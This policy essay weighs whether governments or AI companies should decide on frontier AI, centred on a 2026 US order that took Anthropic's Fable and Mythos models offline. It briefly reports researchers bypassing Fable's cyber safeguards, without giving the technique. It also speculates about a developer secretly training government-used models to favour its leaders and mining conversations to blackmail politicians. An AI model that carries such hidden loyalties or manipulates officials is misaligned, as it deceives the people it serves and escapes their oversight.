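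The question is less helpful in this dispute because Congress, as well as Hegseth or Amodei, could have decided. The two limits also raise different problems for democracy. An elected government is the natural judge of how much risk to accept from an autonomous weapon in war. Mass surveillance of citizens, however, can weaken elections, because officials who can track every opponent, journalist and donor are harder to vote out. A supplier's refusal to help with surveillance therefore damages democratic control less than its refusal to help with a weapon.

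### What a statute could settle

Another court ruling could decide what "supply-chain risk" means, but not whether the armed forces should use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a person's approval. None of the four decisions addressed that question. Congress could decide it, and in the defence act for 2025 it already declared a US policy that AI should not compromise human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

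A useful statute would define mass surveillance and specify whether it includes data that an agency buys. It would also specify which weapons need a person's approval, for which decisions, and who may grant emergency exceptions. The rules would then bind the department whichever model it used, including an open-weight model with no supplier. Courts could enforce them in some cases, and an inspector general with access to classified records could check compliance in the rest. Such a statute would address Anthropic's complaint that the law lags behind the technology and give the department one set of rules instead of a different set for each supplier.

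Companies would not have to agree with Congress. If the law allowed autonomous weapons and Anthropic still thought Claude too unreliable to control one, Anthropic could decline the work and the department could buy elsewhere. Congress could protect both choices by amending the 2018 law so that a risk must involve deception or hostile intent. The department could then refuse to buy because of an openly stated contract term, but could no longer call the seller a threat because of it. In return, Congress could require suppliers to state their limits before the military comes to depend on them and to give several months' notice before leaving.

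Congress might also write a bad law or permit everything the department asks for. Anthropic would then have lost a public debate to legislators whom voters can remove, and it would still be free not to sell.

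## Whether governments would decide better than companies

Giving Congress or a regulator final authority over AI would not ensure that they decide well. Arguments about government control of AI often confuse three questions: who has the right to decide, who knows enough to decide well, and who is accountable for the result. These are easy to distinguish in medicine, where a patient has the right to refuse an operation, the surgeon knows far more about it, and a court can hold a careless surgeon liable. In debates about AI, people point out that nobody elected the head of OpenAI and conclude that officials would choose more safely, or point out that officials barely understand the models and conclude that companies have the right to expose strangers to danger.

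An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger to accept for AI's benefits, because that is a judgement about values that knowing how a model works does not settle. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology. He may be right, but some of those bad things would happen to people who never agreed to the trade. A government has this better claim only when it acts within the law, so an official with no legal power to ban a model has no better claim than the company that built it.

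Whether governments also know enough to decide well, and whether they answer for their mistakes, depends more on how they behave. The fullest test so far is the June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The directive of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

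Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government learned of it almost by accident. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the problem and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials.

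Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on Friday. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official says the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to supply either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls this the first export control to target specific AI models.

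Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which made the order much broader than a ban on sales abroad. It covered a French exchange student in Boston, for example, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Even some Anthropic employees lost access. The order took effect at once, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

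The government seems to have wanted the models taken offline. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant this, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that account is right, officials used an export law to withdraw a product from Americans.

### How good the evidence was

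Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that the technique exposed nothing other public models could not find. It later reported that in its own tests, several weaker models, including some from OpenAI and Moonshot, matched what Fable had done. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so neither the tests nor her assessment is fully independent. But a group of cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness.

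David Sacks, the government's former AI adviser, made its fullest public case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the official did not give the results.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument. If an attacker could get the same help from an older model, withdrawing Fable protected almost nobody. The best argument for acting anyway is that officials could not know on Friday whether a small gap would lead to a larger one. Anthropic itself had warned that, without safeguards, Fable "could be misused to cause serious damage". These concerns would justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but they are much weaker grounds for a shutdown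 of nearly three weeks or a letter that gave no reasons.

Officials may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* also mentions a single-source claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If this was the concern, restricting Mythos alone would have dealt with it without affecting Fable's users. Because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell what the order was meant to achieve, so they can't judge whether it worked.

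The legal basis is uncertain too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet without receiving a copy is not an export. Rozenshtein still finds the government's authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

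### How the order ended

By Sunday, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. The Commerce Department led the technical talks, and the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and two White House offices took part. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, according to the US official. The company eventually adopted a new filter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

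On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected American organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

The official told Axios that Anthropic had eventually understood it needed to be on the government's side. Anthropic concluded instead that the government needs a lasting, transparent process, set in law, that applies equally to every developer. It also said that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless the safeguards were very good by the industry's standards but still not good enough for the NSA. A published test report could have resolved the discrepancy.

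The episode is mildly encouraging about governments' ability to understand private models. Public experts examined one, rejected the first repair and got a better one. But they did this after the shutdown, even though the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The officials who ordered the shutdown could have consulted people who understood the model, but no established procedure required it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* attributes this to the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions".

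### Voluntary access, with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to handle such cases calmly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a process that works roughly like this:

1. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
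2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building falls into this category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems early.

A draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process.

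The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Lutnick's letter did not contradict this, because it relied on a different law, but it made the process feel much less voluntary. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". On June 26 a second developer said that, at the government's request, it was limiting its newest models to partners whose names it had shared with officials. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

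The new framework existed by September, but the public could not read it. On September 9 a coalition of 28 groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish it. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute, where Thierer works. They accepted that parts of it might need to stay secret but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies entrench themselves.

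It makes sense to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but there is much less reason to hide the deadlines, the name of the official who decides, or how a company can appeal.

### What CAISI can do

CAISI would be the natural place for the government's expertise, but the executive order does not name it. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In June a House committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

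The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated what CAISI has and what it would need.

| Annual budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal year 2026, including part of a loan | about $15 million |
| The White House's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Enough for basic tests and standards | $26 million |
| Enough for everything the administration's AI plan asks of it | $84 million |
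| The same share of government spending as Britain's AI Security Institute | $850 million |

CAISI's $15 million would cover a little over three hours of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The think tank puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI could afford at most 42, with almost nothing left for computing. These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because testing a model costs far less than building one, and a few dozen good people with full access could learn a lot. Money is probably also the easiest part to fix. FedScoop reports that the House bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, and the committee's leading Democrat said she would have supported it. Obernolte withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI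 needed.

CAISI's independence looks harder to secure. In June, after press reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let the research come out (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's institute still appeared in July, but CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned that month after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026). By November CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House (ABC News, 2026).

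The companies still know much more than the government does. A larger budget could narrow the gap within a few years, but knowledge that stays inside the White House does not help Congress, the courts or voters judge what officials do with it.

### Who answers for a mistake

| Check | Who can use it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **On a government** | | |
| Elections | American voters | One vote covers every issue, and foreigners have none |
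| Courts | People whom a decision harms | Export law allows only narrow challenges |
| Congress | Members, through hearings, budgets and laws | The president's allies may control it, and the president can veto its laws |
| Public records | Anyone who files a request | Officials can withhold classified material and trade secrets |
| **On a company** | | |
| Shareholders | Owners, in proportion to their votes | They profit from growth and bear little of the harm to outsiders |
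| Staff | Researchers whom the company would struggle to replace | Many own shares, and confidentiality rules can keep objections private |
| Customers | Anyone who can switch supplier | The people a model harms may not be customers |
| Liability | People who can prove that the company caused their loss | A disaster can cost more than the company can pay |

Elections are the most powerful check in the table because voters can replace a whole government, while nobody outside Anthropic can vote out Amodei. But elections are slow and poorly suited to judging single decisions. Few people will choose a member of Congress because of one export letter, and the Constitution bars Trump from running for president again.

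Courts and public records normally make up for this. When a US agency writes an ordinary rule, it usually has to publish a draft, respond to comments and give reasons, and a judge can strike the rule down as arbitrary. No company has to do anything similar before releasing a model. But Congress exempted export control decisions from most of these requirements. Challengers have to argue instead that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and courts often dismiss a case once the government withdraws the measure. A government is therefore much easier to hold to account than a company when it acts through published rules, but may be harder when it acts through an unexplained letter.

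The events of 2026 partly support this. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI faced a class action, a federal investigation and questions from the European Commission. It also had to explain itself to customers and staff. The officials behind the June directive faced a lawsuit and much criticism, but they never had to publish a reason for it. This comparison slightly overstates the case for companies, because much of the pressure on OpenAI came from governments.

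Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the brokers' self-regulator, as Google did with FARO. The SEC supervises the brokers' self-regulator, but no similar public body would supervise the new authority.

### What Americans say they want

Austin cites two polls from 2026. In a poll for The Wall Street Journal, 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

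Austin gives neither the full questions nor the sample sizes. In a poll of 1,000 people (an assumed figure), a result of 57 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true figure would probably still be a majority. The wording matters more than this sampling error. A pause oddly drew more support than regulation, even though only a rule could make every company pause. Mentioning safeguards may have made the pause sound more attractive. Quinnipiac's phrase is unusually informative because it names a downside, but "independent" could mean independent of the companies, the government or both.

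None of these questions asked whether people trust officials more than companies, so the answers are evidence that Americans want more caution but only weak evidence that they want the present government to provide it. That government has mostly pushed against caution. In September Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which was then investigating several of them, said the country needed to "win this SI race absolutely", meaning superintelligence. Even a state with excellent experts and a strong legal mandate could make AI more dangerous if its leaders mainly wanted to go faster.

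### When the decision-maker escapes its checks

Elections and courts restrain a government only while it has to respect them, and AI could weaken them by reducing the number of people a ruler needs. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Soldiers can refuse an order, and clerks can leak it or work slowly. A government with enough capable AI agents and autonomous weapons would depend on far fewer people who might resist in these ways.

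Governments have also abused surveillance. In the 1960s the FBI bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and ran secret campaigns to disrupt political groups. Neither Congress nor the courts stopped them. The campaigns became public after burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971 and sent copies to newspapers. If AI agents had written the reports and chosen the targets, a handful of loyal officials could have run the whole operation, and fewer people would have had anything to leak. But an AI system can record every instruction it receives. If an independent court or inspector held those records, officials might find it harder to hide an illegal order than in the 1960s.

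A company has no army or police force, and the state can arrest its executives. It could most plausibly gain power like the state's through its customers. If ministries and armed forces ran on one developer's models, someone at the company could secretly train those models to favour its leaders, and ordinary tests might miss it. The company could also use information from millions of private conversations with its models to blackmail or manipulate politicians. Large companies have more immediate ways to influence a government, such as lobbying, so this is a danger for a future in which AI does much of the state's work.

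The worst case is probably cooperation between a government and an AI company, because each is an important check on the other. A president could offer contracts and protection from prosecution, and a company could supply models that obey without question. This is a serious argument against putting the frontier developers under direct presidential command. It is also a reason not to let a single developer supply the whole government.

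The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials could use safety restrictions as political leverage over companies. The June directive gives some reason to suspect this. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, it did not impose the same controls on rivals, and Hegseth publicly celebrated. But Sacks said that weekend that the problem should be easy to resolve, the government lifted the order within three weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold by early July. This looks more like improvisation than a plan to destroy one company. A less scrupulous government could use the same power to do that, and it would be hard to prove without stated reasons.

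### Which government should decide

The US government switched off Fable for everybody, though Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. British users lost access without warning, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before release. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the order was meant to stop cyberattacks but ended up hurting the people who defend against them. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

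American elections give people outside the United States no say in whether a model is released or withdrawn, though either decision can harm them. Releasing a dangerous model can harm them even if their own government bans it, because an attacker in another country can still use it against them. Withdrawing a useful model can harm them if, for example, a hospital relies on it to find security flaws.

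Letting each country decide for its own territory works for harms that stay there, such as those from an unfair hiring tool, but it can't keep out attacks from abroad. A veto for every affected government would protect people from reckless releases, but the most cautious government would then decide for the whole world. Only the state where a developer keeps its weights and staff can act within hours, so in an emergency it will probably act first, whatever governments have agreed. Other countries have a better chance of influencing what happens before and after the emergency.

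Most governments cannot build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power, and that the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If the cost triples annually, a country that can barely afford to train a leading model today will need 27 times as much money to do so in three years. A more realistic defence is to run an open-weight model on domestic computers, though the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing their successors.

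Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, but the history of satellite navigation suggests that allies may not fully trust them. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Few countries could build their own frontier AI, so even an imperfect guarantee would be worth having. It could provide for notice, reasons and a quick appeal, and list in advance the foreign hospitals, banks and power companies that would keep access during a shutdown. In June the government took two weeks to write its first exemptions, and the only outside organisations they covered were American.

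## Principles for when a state should step in

The officials who shut down Claude Fable 5 and the companies that want binding rules agree that a state may sometimes overrule an AI developer, but they disagree about when. Law and political philosophy offer at least six reasons for intervening, and a rule that limits what the state may do once it has one.

| Principle | In one sentence |
|---|---|
| External harm | The state may restrict a decision that damages, or will probably damage, people who had no part in it. |
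| Irreversible harm | The state may act before anyone has proved a danger if the damage would be serious and nobody could undo it. |
| State functions | Only public officials may use the state's own powers or make the choices that commit it to a course of action. |
| A say for everyone affected | Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. |
| Freedom from unchecked power | Nobody should hold a power over other people that those people cannot check, even if the holder never uses it. |
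| Public dependence | The state may set terms for a private service that the public needs and cannot replace. |
| Least intrusive measure | The state should use the mildest measure that achieves its aim. |

### Where the principles come from

In *On Liberty*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that society may restrain people only to protect others. He did not think this argument protected sellers, though defenders of business often borrow it. He called trade "a social act" and favoured free trade because it gave people cheap and good products. By this reasoning, a company can't claim that releasing a model is its own affair, though it can argue that leaving the company alone produces better results. Mill also denied that harm to others always justifies interference. For example, someone who wins a job in a crowded profession hurts the losers, but Mill thought society was right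 to allow it.

The blogger Luise Freese argues in *If the Risk Is Social, the Decision Cannot Remain Private* (2026) that owning a technology gives a company no right to set the level of risk for everybody else. This is a good argument for limits, but it doesn't follow that the state should make the decision itself. Drivers also put strangers at risk, and the state sets speed limits but lets them choose their own journeys.

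The best-known legal statement about irreversible harm is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It says states should not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, for AI, control over a decision nobody can reverse means being able to stop it beforehand. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of such a decision.

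The rule about state functions comes from American procurement. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy told agencies which work they may never give to contractors because it is "inherently governmental". Some work, such as arresting people, is governmental by its nature. Other work becomes governmental if a contractor's choice would commit the government to one of several courses of action, unless existing guidance limits the choice and an official can override it. The guidance lists combat, military command, foreign policy and the direction of intelligence operations as governmental, but giving advice normally does not count.

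This guidance restricts what the government may give away but doesn't cover what it may take from a company, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Its definition isn't the only official one. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* compares two that differ little in their core wording, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.301 Definitions* (2026) still refers to the one in a 2003 budget circular.

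A maxim of Roman law held that what affects everyone should have everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl revived the idea in 1970 as a principle of democracy. Belfield suggests that advanced AI may change society so deeply that it requires democratic consent. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Nobody knows whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, so the philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. People can also have a say without a vote, such as a chance to comment on a draft rule.

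Freedom from unchecked power is the central idea of republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party). Philip Pettit, its leading modern defender, points out that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could become cruel at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to technology companies and argues that their power over users can make people unfree even when the companies don't use it. It proposes giving users some control over the algorithms. On this view, Anthropic's careful handling of Mythos does not excuse the lack of any outside check on it. The same objection applies to officials who can withdraw a model by letter without explaining why.

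Courts have long allowed special rules for services the public can't avoid using. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses, which western farmers relied on to reach their markets. The Cairo Review expects frontier AI to become a similar case of "private ownership, public dependence". A state can also reduce its dependence. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells agencies to keep enough skilled staff to continue critical work if a contractor fails, either in-house or with another supplier.

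Many constitutional courts require the government to choose the least intrusive measure when it restricts a right. Amodei has asked for something similar in AI policy, advising governments to "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done" (quoted in Frazier (2026), *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). Mill worked through an early example, the sale of poisons, which he would have banned only if murder were their sole use. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make honest purchases expensive or impossible, so he preferred a warning label and a register of who bought what and why. A modern equivalent would be a register of the customers who use a model's most powerful hacking abilities.

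### External harm in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that will earn it $10 billion, and its owners keep that profit whatever happens. The release also has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage.

| Billions of dollars | The firm | Society, without users' benefits | Society, with users' benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
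| Profit | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Benefit to users | not counted | not counted | +15 |
| Expected damage | −1 | −20 | −20 |
| Total | +9 | −10 | +5 |

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion would earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage to society is $20 billion, but the firm's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. The firm would therefore release the model even if users gained nothing and society lost $10 billion overall. If users gained $15 billion, society would be $5 billion better off, and stopping the release would be a mistake.

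External harm is a reason to examine the release, but the decision depends on the estimates. With the users' benefits included, society gains if the chance of disaster is below 1.25 percent, while the firm gains if it is below 10 percent. If the chance is between those two figures, the firm profits from the release but everyone else is worse off.

Evaluators have to estimate such a probability, because nobody can release the model repeatedly and count how often disaster follows. Suppose careful evaluators put it between 0.5 and 3 percent. Society's expected result then ranges from a gain of $15 billion to a loss of $35 billion. With a range that wide, the firm can probably go ahead if the state has to prove that the release does more harm than good, but probably can't if the firm has to prove the opposite. The firm knows the model best, but it would profit at almost any plausible probability,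 so its own estimate should not be decisive.

A government's estimate can be biased too. Suppose the true chance of damage is 2 percent, half the damage would fall abroad, and all the profits and benefits would stay at home. The world's expected loss from the release is $15 billion, but a government that counts only its own citizens would expect a gain of $5 billion and approve it.

Better liability rules would narrow the gap between a firm's incentive to reduce risk and society's interest in reducing it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, compared negligence with strict liability, under which a firm pays for any damage it causes, however careful it was. Suppose a firm's expected liability is $1 billion, and an $800 million safeguard would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the firm only $500 million, so the firm would not buy it. Under negligence,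 if a court would treat the safeguard as proper care, buying it would remove the whole $1 billion liability, so the firm would buy it. But if the safeguard cost $5 billion, the firm would refuse under either rule, even though the safeguard would save society $10 billion.

Insurance is of limited help. Full cover at a fair price would cost the firm $20 billion, and $19 billion of that would pay for losses the firm would not bear if it were uninsured. Shavell shows that such a firm has little reason to buy insurance. The state could require the firm to buy it, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 1 percent of the damage in the example.

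Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked which developers could pay $20 billion themselves. The technology giants clearly could, smaller startups probably could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Anthropic has since grown enough that it probably could, but it remains unclear whether it could pay for a disaster a hundred times larger. Trout still favours requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. The insurer would be useful mainly for checking developers' precautions, because Trout thinks overconfidence and the race for customers distort their decisions more than limited assets do.

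The government could compensate victims for losses that insurance does not cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that few scholars want the state to fund such compensation completely unless it is deeply involved or benefits directly, since private companies take most of the risks for profit. A public stake in OpenAI would therefore strengthen victims' case for compensation from the Treasury, but it might also make the company less careful.

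### The same principles in four cases

The table applies the principles to four decisions by AI and cloud companies: Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, Anthropic's refusal of two military uses, OpenAI's pauses in training, and Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli intelligence unit. "Step in" means the principle gives the state a reason to override the company or set conditions. "Too far" means the same reasoning would justify interference almost anywhere.

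| Principle | Withholding a dangerous model | Refusing a military use | Pausing its own training | Cutting off a foreign customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External harm | Leave alone | Leave alone, unless the public is left open to attack | Leave alone | Leave alone, unless losing the service injures people |
| Irreversible harm | Leave alone | Points both ways | Leave alone | Step in if people could die before finding a new supplier |
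| State functions | Does not apply | The state commands its forces, but the company chooses what to sell | Does not apply | Step in: too far |
| A say for everyone affected | Step in: too far | Step in: too far | Step in: too far | Step in, but for whom? |
| Freedom from unchecked power | Step in: ask for reasons | Leave alone if other suppliers exist | Leave alone | Step in: ask for reasons |
| Public dependence | Does not apply yet | Step in if there is no substitute | Leave alone while existing services run | Step in: require notice |
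| Least intrusive measure | Publish how the company chose who gets access | Buy from another supplier | None | A notice period |
| Overall | Mostly agree | Conflict | Mostly agree | Conflict |

The principles come closest to agreeing that a state should not step in when a company pauses its own work. Customers and investors may lose money, but the company can start again, and its power over other people does not grow in the meantime. Only the principle that everyone affected should have a say supports intervention, because a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug has an interest in the company's schedule. That principle seems too broad, since it would also give the patient a say in how many holidays the researchers take.

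Mill wrote that people pursuing a legitimate aim often deprive others of a good they had reason to expect, and that this alone doesn't justify interference. By that reasoning, a state shouldn't step in merely because a developer withholds a model. However, the organisations that Anthropic left out of its early-access programme had no way to object. Requiring developers to publish their selection criteria and hear objections would address that without forcing them to release a dangerous model.

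The military case is harder because both sides can appeal to the same principles. A model's mistake could cause deaths, but so could the lack of a useful weapon, and neither harm can be undone. Both sides can also cite the danger of unchecked power. A sole supplier could dictate terms to an army, but a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance is a check on the state.

The rule about state functions supports the Pentagon's claim to command its own forces, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell to the Pentagon. It also casts some doubt on OpenAI's power to block individual requests, because the procurement guidance says officials should be able to override a contractor's choices. The guidance also warns against approval that is only a "rubber stamp" because officials depend on the contractor's superior knowledge. By the same reasoning, an officer who can't judge a model's list of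 targets doesn't really make the decision by approving it.

Cutting off a foreign customer can stop harm to others, but it can also hurt a customer that depends on the service. The right notice period depends on what the customer is doing. A hospital that relies on a cloud service needs months to move its records, but giving months of notice to a unit that is unlawfully recording a population's calls would prolong the harm. Foreign policy belongs to the state, but if every refusal to sell abroad counted as foreign policy, no company could choose its foreign customers. Giving everyone affected a say does not settle the matter either, because those affected include both the Palestinians on the recordings and the Israelis whom the unit is supposed to protect.

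In all four cases, a company held back. If it had instead released the model, sold the surveillance tool, resumed training too early or kept the customer, the state would have had much stronger reasons to act, because the harm would have been irreversible and fallen on people outside the company. A law can reflect this difference by letting officials stop a dangerous activity without letting them force a company to carry one out.

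### What each measure should require

The more an intervention costs, the stronger the evidence of danger needed to justify it. In the invented example, banning the model for good would cost $25 billion in lost profit and benefits, so a ban is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 1.25 percent, or 1 in 80. A month's delay that cost $500 million and gave testers an even chance of finding and fixing the fault would be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were above 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

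The scale below applies that reasoning, borrowing standards of proof that courts already use.

| Measure | What the state should have to show | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to a regulator | The information concerns a serious risk; no suspicion of the particular company | A court challenge to the rule |
| Inspection or outside testing | This kind of model could plausibly cause serious harm | A quick ruling on the inspector's independence and access |
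| Emergency stop | Reasonable grounds to expect serious harm before a hearing could take place | A hearing within days; the order ends unless a judge renews it |
| Lasting restriction | The risk is more likely than not above the level the law allows, and milder measures would not reduce it enough | A full hearing with written reasons |
| Forced supply or takeover | Clear and convincing evidence of a grave need that no other supplier or measure can meet, plus the legislature's approval | A hearing beforehand, and compensation |

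To impose a lasting restriction, the state should have to show that the risk probably exceeds a level lawmakers have set in advance. It should not have to prove that a disaster is more likely than not, because that standard would rule out a lasting restriction on a model with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

An emergency stop needs the strictest time limit, because officials impose it before anyone has tested their evidence. An American federal court can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it for good cause. The June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days and did not need a judge's approval. Secrecy is a weak reason to forgo that approval, since judges already read classified evidence in private.

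The right to appeal should extend beyond companies. A foreign hospital that loses access to a model may have a stronger complaint than the developer. People who think a regulator has ignored a danger also need a remedy, and American law gives them very little. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Congress could at least require a regulator to answer a serious warning in writing.

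A court can review a decision only if someone has recorded how it was made. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record, before each important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still stop it. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, and an outside supervisor would receive the full evidence and the objectors' names. Officials who restrict a model could keep the same kind of record.

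Reviewers should then judge the decision by what people knew at the time. A release with a 1 percent chance of disaster will turn out well 99 times in 100, so a good outcome is only weak evidence that the release was wise. Judging only by results can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

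### Acting early or waiting for a disaster

American drug law shows the harm that can occur when a state waits to step in. In 1937, a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to hold up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, although she had no proof that the drug caused birth defects. Thalidomide caused severe malformations in thousands of children in other countries, but in only a small number in the United States.

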